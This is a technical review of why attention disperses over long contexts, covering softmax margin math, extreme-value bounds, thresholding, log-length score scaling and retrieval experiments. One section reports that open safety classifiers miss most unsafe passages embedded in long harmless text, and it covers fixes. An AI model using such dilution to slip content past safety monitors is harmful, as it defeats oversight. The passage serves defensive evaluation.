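Having a model write out intermediate reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Bansal and colleagues show that a generated token can receive the relevant token's content only in proportion to the attention weight it puts on that token. If every generated token puts 1% of its weight there, the signal stays weak at each step. The signal can get stronger if one of them puts substantial weight on the relevant passage and copies it, because later tokens can then attend to the copy.

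They propose changing the queries instead, by briefly training the query matrices on the text while leaving the keys and values unchanged. They prove that if the training loss is the negative logarithm of the relevant token's attention weight, a small step moves the query towards the relevant key and away from the weighted average of all keys, which widens the margin. That loss identifies the relevant token, but the method they run trains on predicting the next token in random passages of the text. The proof is therefore a reason to think the method could work, but it does not guarantee a wider margin for a particular question.

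### When the rivals' scores are random

In a simple model of a long irrelevant text, $n$ rival tokens have independent, normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The strongest rival and the sum of all rivals grow at different rates as $n$ increases.

The expected number of rivals above a score $x$ is $n$ times the probability of exceeding $x$, which falls roughly like $e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$. The product drops to around one when $x^2/2\sigma^2 = \log n$, so the strongest rival scores about

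$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \log n}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and a million rivals, that is 5.3. (The formula gives only the leading term and runs a little high; the true average is about 4.9.)

Softmax compares the relevant token with the sum. At temperature 1, the average exponential of a rival's score is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, so the sum is close to $n e^{\sigma^2/2}$. For half the weight, the exponential of the relevant token's score must equal that sum, which means a score of

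$$\log n + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

For a million competing tokens, the required margin is 14.3. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument without assuming normally distributed scores, and finds that the distribution changes only the constant added to $\log n$.

| Rivals (σ = 1) | Score of strongest rival, √(2 log n) | Score needed for half the softmax weight | Softmax weight of a token that only matches the strongest rival |
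|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 9.7 | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 4.8 | 12.0 | 0.07% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 14.3 | 0.01% |

Most of the sum comes from rivals with unremarkable scores. Among a million rivals, about 159,000 score above 1 and together supply half the sum, while the highest-scoring one supplies around 0.01%. A relevant token with a score of 6 has a 99.9% chance of outscoring every rival, yet softmax gives it only 0.02% of the weight, so almost none of its content reaches the output.

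Vasylenko and colleagues note that the expected distance between the highest and lowest of $n$ normal scores grows like $2\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$, which is about $10.5\sigma$ for a million tokens. This is slower than the $\log n$ growth that softmax requires.

#### How the spread of rival scores changes the gap

At temperature 1, the difference between the two requirements is

$$\log n + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} - \sigma\sqrt{2\log n} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{2 \log n} - \sigma\right)^2$$

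For a million rivals with $\sigma = 1$, the score a relevant token needs under softmax is 9.1 points above the strongest rival's. The gap is only 2.5 points with $\sigma = 3$, where the strongest rival scores 15.8 and the relevant token needs 18.3. It closes when $\sigma$ reaches $\sqrt{2\log n}$. For larger $\sigma$, the formula for the sum no longer holds, because a few of the strongest rivals make up most of the sum.

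Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, analyse this change in untrained networks. They treat a row of attention as a Random Energy Model, which in statistical physics describes a system whose states have random energies. In the limit of long sequences, attention is almost even when the standard deviation of the scores is below a critical value, and concentrates on a few arbitrary tokens above it. A 60-layer model failed to train when it started in either condition. Similarity between the tokens raises the critical value, because variation that all scores share cancels in softmax. The sum in softmax's denominator starts to fluctuate irregularly at half the critical value, which is a standard deviation of about 2.6 for a million unrelated tokens.

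Lowering the temperature has the same effect as spreading the scores. A relevant token gets half the weight when its score is $\theta \log n + \sigma^2/(2\theta)$, which is lowest at $\theta = \sigma/\sqrt{2 \log n}$. For $\sigma = 1$ and a million competing tokens, this temperature is 0.19 and the required score is again about 5.3. In this model, softmax can match a threshold to leading order if its temperature falls as the context grows, which is the idea behind multiplying scores by a function of $\log n$.

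### An extreme-value account of retrieval failure

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, use the strongest rival to derive a limit on accuracy. Their model has one relevant item, whose score never exceeds $\gamma$, and $N$ rivals with independent normal scores. It also assumes that accuracy is at most a base rate $a_0$, such as the rate from guessing, whenever the relevant item's weight falls below some level $\rho$. Accuracy then satisfies

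$$A_N \le a_0 + (1 - a_0)\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma + \theta \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}{\sigma}\right)\right]^N$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The proof needs only one strong rival. If any rival reaches the score in the numerator, it is enough on its own to push the relevant item's weight to $\rho$ or below. The bracket is the probability that one rival stays under that score, and all $N$ must do so.

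If the relevant token scores 4, $\sigma = 1$, the base rate is 10% and the required weight is one half, accuracy can be at most 97% with 1,000 rivals, 76% with 10,000 and 14% with 100,000. With a million rivals, the bound falls to the base rate. For high accuracy to remain possible as $N$ grows, $\gamma$ has to grow like $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$.

That growth is necessary but generally not sufficient. Ghaffari and colleagues mention a second way to fail, in which no single rival outscores the relevant item but the denominator keeps growing. In the example with 1,000 rivals, this failure is far more severe than the first. The relevant item's softmax weight at temperature 1 is only about 3%, well below the required half, so accuracy can't exceed 10% under the model's assumption. The 97% bound is correct but very loose, because it ignores every rival except the strongest.

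$N$ in the theorem is the number of distractors with a real chance of scoring close to the relevant item, not the length of the context. Ghaffari and colleagues call it the effective distractor count. If a preliminary selection step keeps $K$ distractors, $K$ replaces $N$ in the bound, but the bound gains a term for the chance that the step discards the relevant item.

The assumption about accuracy is also strong, since a later layer can sometimes recover an answer from a very small attention weight, as in Chiang and Cholak's hand-built network. Ghaffari and colleagues tested the assumption about scores in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B, using prompts with 20, 50 or 100 irrelevant sentences. For each head, they standardised the logarithms of the attention weights on the sentences. In Llama, the average maximum was 2.29, 2.63 and 2.96 respectively, close to the values of 2.45, 2.80 and 3.04 given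 by $\sqrt{2\log N}$. Gemma's averages were similarly close at 20 and 100 sentences, but its average at 50 was 4.18.

The agreement is weaker evidence for normally distributed scores than it looks, because at such small $N$, $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ is well above the true average maximum of normal variables, which is 1.87, 2.25 and 2.51 for the three values of $N$. The strongest competing tokens in Llama therefore scored about 20% higher than they would if scores were normally distributed, which fits the heavier tails that Ghaffari and colleagues found in both models.

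### What a threshold has to clear

Suppose an attention function gives zero weight to every token scoring below a threshold $\tau$ and divides all the weight among the rest. If a million rivals have normally distributed scores with $\sigma = 1$, a threshold of 5.3 leaves about a 7% chance that any of them exceeds it. A relevant token with a score of 6 exceeds the threshold, and if no rival does, it receives all the weight, compared with 0.02% under softmax at temperature 1. The many rivals with middling scores, which add up in the softmax denominator, have no effect here. Going from 1,000 rivals to a million raises the strongest rival's score by 1.5 points, but it raises the score a relevant token needs to keep the same softmax weight by 6.9.

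If all the other tokens have the same score, adding more of them doesn't raise the highest score among them. Vasylenko and colleagues prove that in this case entmax, which computes its threshold from the scores, needs a margin that does not depend on $n$.

When rival tokens have random scores, a fixed threshold eventually fails as the context grows. At $\tau = 4$, the expected number of rivals that pass is 0.03 among 1,000 but 32 among a million, which is the reason to raise the threshold with context length. The right level also depends on $\sigma$, which can differ between heads and queries. A threshold that is too high removes the relevant token completely.

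A threshold's advantage over softmax depends on the tail of the score distribution. If the chance of exceeding a score $s$ falls like $e^{-2s}$, the strongest of a million rivals scores about 6.9, while softmax needs the relevant token to score about 14.5. Both scores grow in proportion to $\log n$, and the threshold's advantage is only a factor of two. A threshold has no advantage against a rival that matches or outscores the relevant token, because any threshold low enough to keep the relevant token also keeps that rival.

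## Whether dispersion explains failures on long inputs

Language models put less attention weight on the relevant text as inputs get longer, and their answers get worse. But a longer input usually also contains more text that resembles the relevant passage, so the decline could come from many low-scoring tokens or from a few high-scoring irrelevant ones. Thresholded attention helps only when the low-scoring tokens are the cause.

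### Longer lists have closer runners-up

Veličković and colleagues asked Gemma 2B for the maximum of a list of numbers and plotted the entropy of every attention head in the model's first layer. Entropy rose as the list grew. That fits the theory, but the plot shows raw rather than normalised entropy and doesn't show whether the model answered correctly.

Their max retrieval task links attention to accuracy more directly. The single-head network was right 98.6% of the time on 16 items, the largest size it was trained on. Its accuracy fell to 81.3% on 256 items, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384, where guessing would give 10%. The head's attention weights flattened over the same range.

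Besides increasing dispersion, a longer list brings the highest priorities closer together. When priorities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average gap between the two highest is about 0.06 in a list of 16 and 0.001 in a list of 1,024. The network's accuracy alone therefore can't show whether it fails because there are more items or because it has to make finer distinctions.

### Neutral and competing text at equal length

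*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* separates the effect of length from that of competing content by holding length fixed and changing only the content. Each text contains one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", at a random depth, and ends by asking for that code. The rest of the text is either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made up of statements in the same form about things from a list of 51 nouns. The study ran 126,473 trials on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. It measures loss as the drop in the log-probability of the correct code, compared with a text that contains only the statement and the question.

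Neutral text barely affected performance. With 8K to 32K tokens of it, Qwen2.5-1.5B had an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00, and its median loss never exceeded 0.006 nats. When competing statements filled the same positions, accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21, and the median loss rose from 2.82 nats at 8K to 4.76 at 32K. Three of the other models also stayed accurate with neutral text at the lengths tested, up to 4K tokens. The exception was OLMo-2-1B, whose accuracy was 0.91 at 2,048 tokens.

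Most of the drop in accuracy came from contradictions. The texts drew on only 51 nouns, so some statements gave the river a different code. Texts of 512 tokens had an average of 0.8 such contradictions, and texts of 32K tokens had about 50. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without a contradiction and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. Statements about other nouns mattered far less. When the study inserted up to five of them, their number explained at most 0.3% of the variance in loss.

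A contradiction is a harder test than most distractors because nothing in the text indicates which code is correct, so even a model with perfect attention would have to guess. If it divided its probability evenly among the correct code and $k$ false ones, its loss would be $\log(k+1)$. The table compares this loss with the losses of Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens.

| False codes for the same noun | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
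|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss (nats) | 0.03 | 1.37 | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.71 | 3.26 | 3.45 |
| Loss from an even guess (nats) | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.79 | at least 1.95 |

With 50 false codes, guessing evenly among the codes would give a loss of 3.9 nats, which is most of the 4.76 measured at 32K. The rest could also arise without an attention failure. A model that confidently picks one code at random has a higher average loss than one that spreads its probability across the codes, because log loss penalises confident errors heavily. Much of the loss would therefore remain under any form of attention.

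The result for neutral text is more informative about dispersion. A small model still found one sentence among about 32,000 unrelated tokens. It is still unknown how much harm a long run of similar but consistent statements does, because every competing text of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction.

#### Attention on the evidence

The study also measured the attention weight $a$ that the final token put on the correct statement, averaged over the eight heads that attend most to that statement in the short text. Depending on the model, $a$ averaged between 0.51 and 0.77 in the short texts, and between 0.17 and 0.31 among competing statements. In texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, $\log(1/a)$ explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B between 8K and 32K tokens, $\log(1/a)$ explained about a third of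 the variance, and length explained 2% to 3%.

The measured loss rises by 1.40 to 3.97 nats for each extra nat of $\log(1/a)$, whereas it would rise by one nat if the probability of the right answer were proportional to $a$. The relationship also has a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stays near zero until $a$ falls to about 0.35 and then climbs steeply, so the model can lose around half of its usual attention to the evidence with little effect on the loss.

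Part of the contrast with length comes from the study's design. Length varied only fourfold within each of the main analyses, which limits how much variance it could explain. The contradictions also produced much of the variation in both attention and loss. In texts without contradictions, $\log(1/a)$ explained only 2% to 10% of the variance. The study did not alter the attention weights to see whether the answers changed, so its evidence is correlational. It also used only one synthetic retrieval task and models with at most 3 billion parameters.

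### The dispute over hidden text

According to *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Du and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, that length alone does harm. They hid the distracting tokens from attention but kept counting their positions, so the remaining tokens stayed as far apart as before. Performance still dropped by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens. Dispersion didn't cause this drop, because hidden tokens take no attention weight.

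The newer study repeated the test with 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With 30,000 hidden tokens between the question and the answer options, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B fell by 11 to 18 percentage points. As a control, the study compared hidden and visible copies of the same neutral text on the retrieval task. At 32K tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B had an accuracy of 0.96 to 0.99 when it could attend to the neutral text and 0.48 to 0.54 when it couldn't.

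Hiding the text did more harm than leaving it visible, which is evidence against length as the cause. The study attributes the harm to the long jump in position numbers that hiding text leaves, since such jumps never occur in training. The effect varies in size between models and was only 0.1 to 0.4 nats in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

The control answers the question for this retrieval task, but not for questions that require reasoning. On MMLU, the comparison with visible filler stops at 4,096 tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler and, at that length, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with the same text hidden and 36.0% with visible whitespace. Whitespace contains no rival answers, so padding can evidently lower accuracy without adding competing statements.

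### Passages on the same topic

Contradictions are rarer in practice than passages that discuss the right subject without answering the question. *The First Drop of Ink* calls these passages hard distractors. It finds them with a keyword search of Wikipedia and uses a language model to discard any that contain the answer. It then mixes them with easier text, either one repeated filler passage or random Wikipedia passages, and varies the proportions while keeping the input length fixed. The questions come from four standard datasets.

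The first hard distractors reduced accuracy the most. At 128K tokens, for example, replacing the first 10% of the repeated filler with hard distractors caused 58% of the total fall in Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions. If every replacement had reduced accuracy equally, the first 10% would have caused only 10% of the fall. The pattern also appeared in most of the other models and datasets, including an 80-billion-parameter model.

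Attention scores may explain this. In the Llama-3.1-8B heads that retrieve information, the relevant passage scored 7 to 10 points above the repeated filler but only 2 to 3 above the hard distractors. On average, a hard-distractor token added about 340 times as much to the softmax denominator as a filler token.

These margins make it possible to estimate how much harm each kind of text does. Suppose the relevant passage has 125 tokens, the distractors have 128,000, and a proportion $p$ of them are hard. With margins of 8.5 over filler and 2.5 over hard distractors, the relevant passage's share of the weight is

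$$\frac{125}{125 + 128{,}000\,\left[(1-p)\,e^{-8.5} + p\,e^{-2.5}\right]}$$

The relevant passage receives 83% of the attention with filler alone, 10% when a tenth of the text is hard, and 1% when all of it is. The published formula gives much lower shares because it counts the relevant passage as a single token, but its curve has a similar shape, steep at first and then nearly flat. Both versions use average scores, so they understate the effect of individual tokens with unusually high scores.

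One experiment doesn't fit this account. It began with a context of 131K tokens, of which about 26K were hard distractors and the rest random Wikipedia passages. Removing 84K tokens of random passages, but no hard distractors, improved accuracy about as much as removing hard distractors did in a context with the opposite mixture. If hard distractors accounted for nearly all the competition for attention, removing random passages should have made little difference. Random passages may compete more strongly than the repeated filler used to measure the margins, or longer contexts may reduce accuracy in some other way.

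The paper concludes that once a context contains many hard distractors, filtering helps mainly by shortening the context. A second experiment supports this conclusion less well than it seems to, because shortening the context while keeping the proportion of hard distractors constant also removed about four-fifths of the hard distractors.

#### Low-precision scores

Small margins could also make attention sensitive to rounding. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two open language models, uses "attention score dilution" to describe many keys sharing the same rounded score. If scores of 9.8 and 10.2 both round to 10, the higher-scoring token loses its 1.5-fold advantage in weight. This differs from dispersion because the advantage is lost by removing differences between scores, not by adding more tokens.

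The report gives benchmark results but no measurements of attention weights. On MRCR-128k, which tests whether a model can tell apart items in a long context, a compressed version of the larger model scored 3.63 points below the 16-bit reference when its queries, keys and values were computed with 8-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit arithmetic for that step, the score was still 2.81 points below the reference, because the compressed versions also stored other parts of the model in 4 or 8 bits. The 0.8-point difference between the two compressed versions is barely larger than the standard error of either result. Three other long-context tests showed no clear loss at any of the precisions. The report therefore offers little support for the idea that rounding attention scores causes long-context failures.

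### Retrieval from ten thousand documents

The most detailed argument that dispersion explains these failures comes from a much larger search problem. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model called BlockSearch to find the document that answers a query when the whole collection is in its context. Each document is labeled with a random four-digit code, and the model answers with the code of the document it selects. They trained the model on collections of 256 documents and tested it on up to 10,000, or roughly a million tokens.

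Each document attends only to itself, while the query attends to all of them. Position numbers restart at the beginning of every document, so adding documents doesn't create unfamiliar distances between tokens. The explanation proposed for the hidden-text results therefore can't apply here.

The table gives the percentage of queries for which each system's first answer was correct, on two standard datasets. The dense retriever is a separate model of the same size that converts the query and each document into vectors and picks the closest match. The last four rows show modified versions of BlockSearch.

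| System | MS MARCO, 500 documents | MS MARCO, 2,500 | MS MARCO, 10,000 | HotpotQA, 500 | HotpotQA, 2,500 | HotpotQA, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | 95.5 | 52.8 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 92.2 | 79.5 |
| BlockSearch | 95.8 | 43.8 | 0.2 | 97.0 | 64.2 | 0.5 |
| Constant added to the denominator | 96.5 | 45.2 | 2.5 | 95.0 | 58.0 | 1.0 |
| Scores multiplied by log N | 95.5 | 49.8 | 16.5 | 96.5 | 85.8 | 56.8 |
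| Best 256 documents only | 96.0 | 50.7 | 18.8 | 98.2 | 91.8 | 78.5 |
| Rescaling and selection together | 95.5 | 50.0 | 20.5 | 97.5 | 90.8 | 72.5 |

The dense retriever is a useful control because it doesn't apply softmax across the collection. Adding documents can hurt it only if some of them look like better matches than the correct one, so its decline is due to competition rather than dispersion. The decline is severe on MS MARCO, where the full collection contains 24 hard distractors for each query and the 500-document version, filled at random, averages one for every four queries. The full collection therefore has twenty times as many documents but about a hundred times as many hard distractors.

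Gollapudi and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on MS MARCO. They cite this as a sign that the collapse isn't specific to their model. But Gemini's results stayed within about four points of the dense retriever's at every size, so closely competing documents could account for nearly all of its decline. In contrast, BlockSearch's accuracy fell to 0.5% on a HotpotQA collection where the dense retriever still found the right document 79.5% of the time.

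#### What changes inside the model

Gollapudi and colleagues traced the failure on MS MARCO to layer 19 of 28, where the model determines the first digit of its answer. They split the layer's attention output vector into the part from the relevant document and the part from everything else. The length of the relevant part, as a fraction of the whole output's length, fell from 0.91 with 500 documents to 0.19 with 2,500 and 0.01 with 10,000. The whole output shrank by only 36%, as content from the wrong documents replaced content from the right one.

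In the six heads that carry the retrieval signal, the relevant document's median weight fell from 0.823 to 0.0018. Adding more documents with the same mix of scores can explain only part of this. A collection twenty times larger would divide the odds of attending to the relevant document by 20, which would lower the log-odds by 3.00 nats and leave the document with about 19% of the weight. The measured log-odds fell by 7.94 nats, and the other 4.94 nats came from a drop in the relevant document's score relative to the rest.

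The relevant document's highest score fell from 25.3 to 13.9. Documents don't attend to each other, so its keys hardly changed, and the query must have changed instead. The query depends on what earlier layers have gathered from the collection, so diluted attention in those layers may have reduced the margin in later ones. Documents that compete closely with the relevant one could have the same effect.

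At the largest size, the ranking of documents failed as well as the weights. At least one head in layer 19 ranked the relevant document first for 98% of queries with 500 documents, but for only 8% with 10,000. Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the collapse to dispersion, but sharpening the weights in that layer alone would have emphasised the wrong document for most queries at the largest size.

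#### Rescaling scores and selecting documents

Adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator, a form of attention sink, barely helped. The constant can shrink a head's output when no document scores highly, but it doesn't change the relevant document's weight relative to the others.

Multiplying the scores by $s \log N$, where $N$ is the number of documents and $s$ is learned for each layer, helped much more. Like Chiang and Cholak's multiplier, this can in theory keep the relevant document's weight from shrinking as the collection grows, provided its score margin over a typical document is at least $1/s$. At 10,000 documents, the multiplier raised the relevant document's median weight in layer 19 from 0.0018 to 0.0195. This benefit was smaller than the theory suggests because, as the collection grew, the relevant document's score rose but the combined score of the others rose more.

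The third method removes documents. At layer 16 the model ranks them by attention score, and from the next layer on, the query can attend only to the top 256. On MS MARCO, the relevant document was among those kept for 96% of queries. With this method, accuracy at 10,000 documents was within 1.4 points of the dense retriever's on both datasets.

Removing 9,744 low-ranked documents while keeping the strongest rivals raises BlockSearch's accuracy on HotpotQA from 0.5% to 78.5%, which is the most direct evidence that weak competitors do harm. However, BlockSearch was trained on collections of exactly 256 documents, so the selection also returns its later layers to the number of documents they saw in training. A model trained on larger collections might have learned wider margins and benefited less.

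Rescaling and selection also improved results on LIMIT, a benchmark of short biographies in which the query asks who likes a particular thing. With 10,000 biographies, the model using both methods got 13.5% correct, compared with 0.1% for the unmodified model and 2.9% for the dense retriever. The modified model had scored 50.1% with 46 biographies, so the two methods slow the decline but don't stop it.

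### Harmless text as evidence for the wrong answer

Neutral text greatly reduces performance on a different task, detecting unsafe content. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 configurations of open safety classifiers, models that label a prompt or response as safe or unsafe, by placing an unsafe passage in harmless Wikipedia text. As the total length rose from 256 to 32,768 words, the average share of unsafe texts that the classifiers caught fell from 76% to 25%. Their accuracy on safe texts hardly changed.

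For comparison, Chen and colleagues filled the same lengths with copies of the unsafe passage. As the inputs got longer, the detection rate fell from 85% to 68%, a smaller drop than the 51 percentage points when most of the text was harmless.

The results probably differ from those of the secret-code experiment because the questions differ. In that experiment, the question names the item to find, and the random words don't suggest another code. A safety classifier has to judge the whole text, and every harmless paragraph is evidence for the answer "safe". This resembles Veličković and colleagues' example of one item $a$ among many copies of $b$. Invalid labels also account for some of the drop. In four configurations, they made up between 6.5% and 40% of the outputs at the longest length, and the test counted them as errors.

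Chen and colleagues also changed attention directly, which the secret-code study did not do. In six of the classifiers, attention to the unsafe passage at the point of decision fell by a factor of three to five between the shortest and longest texts. Multiplying that attention by eight in the 5% of heads that most consistently favored the unsafe passage over the filler raised the detection rate by 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads did not help, so low attention causes some of the missed detections. But hiding all the text except the unsafe passage raised the rate by 22 points, from 47.8% to 70.2%, so weak attention in those heads accounts for only part of the harm.

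Splitting the input works better than sharpening attention. One method cuts the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flags the whole text if any piece is unsafe. It raised the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, from 64.9 to 82.0. Lowering the temperature in the selected heads raised it to 76.4. In *The First Drop of Ink*, lowering the temperature to 0.9 in a model trained at 1 reduced accuracy at every proportion of hard distractors, but Chen and colleagues changed only a small set of heads and chose the settings separately for each model and length.

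### Many weak tokens or a few strong rivals

Both kinds of dilution do harm, and how much each one does depends on the task. If the dense retriever's decline measures the harm from close rivals, they account for about 75 of the 96 points BlockSearch lost on MS MARCO but only about 20 of the 97 it lost on HotpotQA. This split is rough because different documents can be close rivals for different models.

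Even a few irrelevant tokens with high attention scores are harmful at any context length. Low-scoring tokens become a problem when there are too many of them for the gap between their scores and those of the relevant tokens to offset. Qwen2.5-1.5B could ignore 32K tokens of random words, but BlockSearch failed on collections forty times larger than those in its training. Fewer low-scoring tokens can be enough to cause problems when they support a particular answer, as harmless text supports a "safe" label from a safety classifier.

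A threshold could help with the weak tokens, much as keeping 256 documents helped BlockSearch. It would help little with MS MARCO queries where a wrong document scores higher than the right one, and it would not help when a text gives the river two different codes.

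## Sharpening softmax as the context grows

Softmax attention can stay concentrated as the context grows if the model lowers the temperature, or equivalently multiplies the scores by a number that grows with the context length. Unlike thresholding, this approach is dense, so every token still gets some weight. Most versions set the multiplier from the number of tokens, and one sets it from the entropy of the attention weights.

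### Why a logarithmic multiplier works

The margin that softmax requires grows with $\log n$, so a multiplier that grows at the same rate should cancel the effect of length. Nakanishi (2025) proposes this in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*. The method multiplies every score by $s \log n$, where $s$ is a number that each head learns. Write $z_j$ for the scores, to keep them apart from $s$. Because $e^{\log n} = n$, the exponentials become powers of $n$:

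$$e^{(s \log n) z_j} = n^{s z_j}, \qquad p_j = \frac{n^{s z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} n^{s z_k}}$$

If one token scores $\Delta$ above all $n - 1$ others, its weight is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,n^{-s\Delta}} \approx \frac{1}{1 + n^{1 - s\Delta}}$$

When the rivals all have the same score, the top token's weight tends to 1 as $n$ grows if its margin over them is above $1/s$, and to 0 if the margin is below $1/s$. At exactly $1/s$, the weight stays at about one half for any $n$. When the rivals' scores differ, Nakanishi shows that the top token's weight tends to 1 if it leads the runner-up by more than $1/s$, and to 0 if the highest and lowest scores differ by less than $1/s$. A head can therefore still average over a long text if its scores are close enough together.

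In Nakanishi's example, one token scores 3, the rest score −2, and $s$ is 0.43, so the margin of 5 is well above the required 2.3. With 10 tokens, ordinary softmax and Scalable-Softmax both give the top token 94% of the weight. With 1,000 tokens, ordinary softmax gives it 13%, while Scalable-Softmax gives it more than 99.9%.

Near the critical margin, the change is much slower, as the table shows.

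| Margin | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/s | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9/s | 39% | 28% | 20% |
| 1.1/s | 61% | 72% | 80% |
| 1.5/s | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

By the margin formula for softmax, keeping the token's share exactly constant requires a multiplier of $\log(n-1)/\Delta$ plus a constant that is zero only when the share is one half.

### Scalable-Softmax in a small language model

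Nakanishi found the logarithm by experiment. A model with 162 million parameters learned a separate multiplier for each context length up to 1,024 tokens, and the learned values closely followed a logarithm plus a constant. Scalable-Softmax leaves out the constant because models without it did better on long texts, even though training loss was lowest with it. Training on short texts may therefore not select the multiplier that works best on long ones.

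For the main comparison, Nakanishi trained models of the same size on about 419 billion tokens, in sequences of 1,024. Scalable-Softmax added only 144 parameters, one per head, and lowered the training loss by about 0.008. Nakanishi then raised the base that sets RoPE's rotation speeds from 10,000 to 500,000 and, without further training, tested the models on texts of up to 20,000 tokens. The Scalable-Softmax model's loss stayed low up to about ten times the training length, while the ordinary model's rose noticeably.

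After fine-tuning on short question-answering examples, the models had to retrieve a seven-digit number hidden in a long text. The ordinary model failed beyond short contexts, but the Scalable-Softmax model still retrieved the number fairly reliably at about ten times the training length. In 100 trials at 8,000 tokens, the ordinary model put almost no attention on the number in any head. Fixing $s$ at 1 hardly changed the loss but made retrieval noticeably worse, so retrieval seems to improve when each head has its own critical margin.

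Changing RoPE's base complicates the comparison because it made the ordinary model worse even at lengths within its training range, where dispersion can't be the reason. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the other model tolerates altered positions better.

Nakanishi also tried adding the multiplier late. One model received it after training, with $s$ set to 0.168 so that the multiplier averaged 1 over the training lengths, and another used it for the last 25,000 of 200,000 training steps. Both retrieved better than the model with ordinary softmax but much worse than the one that used Scalable-Softmax throughout. The model changed after training also had a higher loss on short contexts. With $s = 0.168$, the multiplier is only 0.39 at ten tokens, which makes the attention weights flatter than those the model learned to use.

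*Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) tests whether a growing multiplier helps more than a constant one in HypeNet, a model that combines softmax attention with linear attention. The task was to find a fact in a long text. HypeNet generalised poorly to longer texts with no multiplier, better with a constant multiplier of 1.5, and best with one that grew logarithmically with position.

### Score scaling in YaRN and Qwen

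Developers of large models had already adopted similar multipliers as part of methods for extending the context. *YaRN* (2023) slows some of RoPE's rotations so that long distances stay within the range of angles seen in training, and it also sharpens the attention. If $r$ is the new maximum length divided by the old one, it multiplies all scores by

$$(1 + 0.1 \log r)^2$$

This gives 1.63 for a 16-fold extension and 1.81 for a 32-fold one. The formula is a fit to the multipliers that gave the lowest perplexity in LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.) It was not derived from dispersion, although *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) later explained the benefit as a correction for entropy that rises with the number of tokens. YaRN builds the multiplier into the rotations, so it adds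 no computation. According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 use YaRN to extend their contexts.

*Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a different rule, which the first Qwen models used. When the context is longer than in training, the rule multiplies the scores by $\log n / \log n_{\text{train}}$ to try to keep entropy stable. Bai and colleagues applied it without retraining to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on contexts of 2,048 tokens, and measured perplexity on academic papers.

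| Method | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 39.35 | 469.81 | 2,645.09 |
| Adjusted rotations | 3.59 | 3.66 | 5.71 |
| Adjusted rotations and score scaling | 3.58 | 3.56 | 4.62 |
| Both, with limited attention windows | 3.58 | 3.49 | 4.32 |

Nearly all of the recovery comes from correcting the positions. Scaling the scores adds almost nothing at twice the training length, but at eight times it lowers the loss by another 0.21 nats per token. The limited windows improve perplexity further, but they stop some heads from attending to distant text.

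### The critical rate of scaling

Scaling that is too strong can also do harm. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, derive the boundary in a simplified attention layer. Each token's vector, scaled to length 1, serves as its query, key and value. Every token then has a dot product of 1 with itself and $\rho$ with each other token, where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. The layer multiplies these scores by $\gamma \log n$, so a token's weight on itself is

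$$\frac{n^{\gamma}}{n^{\gamma} + (n-1)\,n^{\gamma\rho}}$$

The two terms in the denominator grow at the same rate when $\gamma = 1 + \gamma\rho$, which gives a critical value of

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

This is Nakanishi's condition again, with a margin of $1 - \rho$. Below the critical value, every token spreads its attention almost evenly, so all tokens receive nearly the same average and move towards a single direction. Above it, each token attends almost entirely to itself, so the layer passes on its input without mixing in other tokens. The table gives the limiting results for $\rho = 0.5$, where the critical value is 2. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two tokens and starts at 0.5. The last column assumes a residual connection that adds the original vector, also of length 1.

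| Multiplier | Weight on itself | Similarity after one layer | Similarity with a residual connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ below 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| γ = 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| γ above 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The gradients that pass through attention vanish below the same critical value and keep their size above it, so weak scaling could also make a deep network harder to train.

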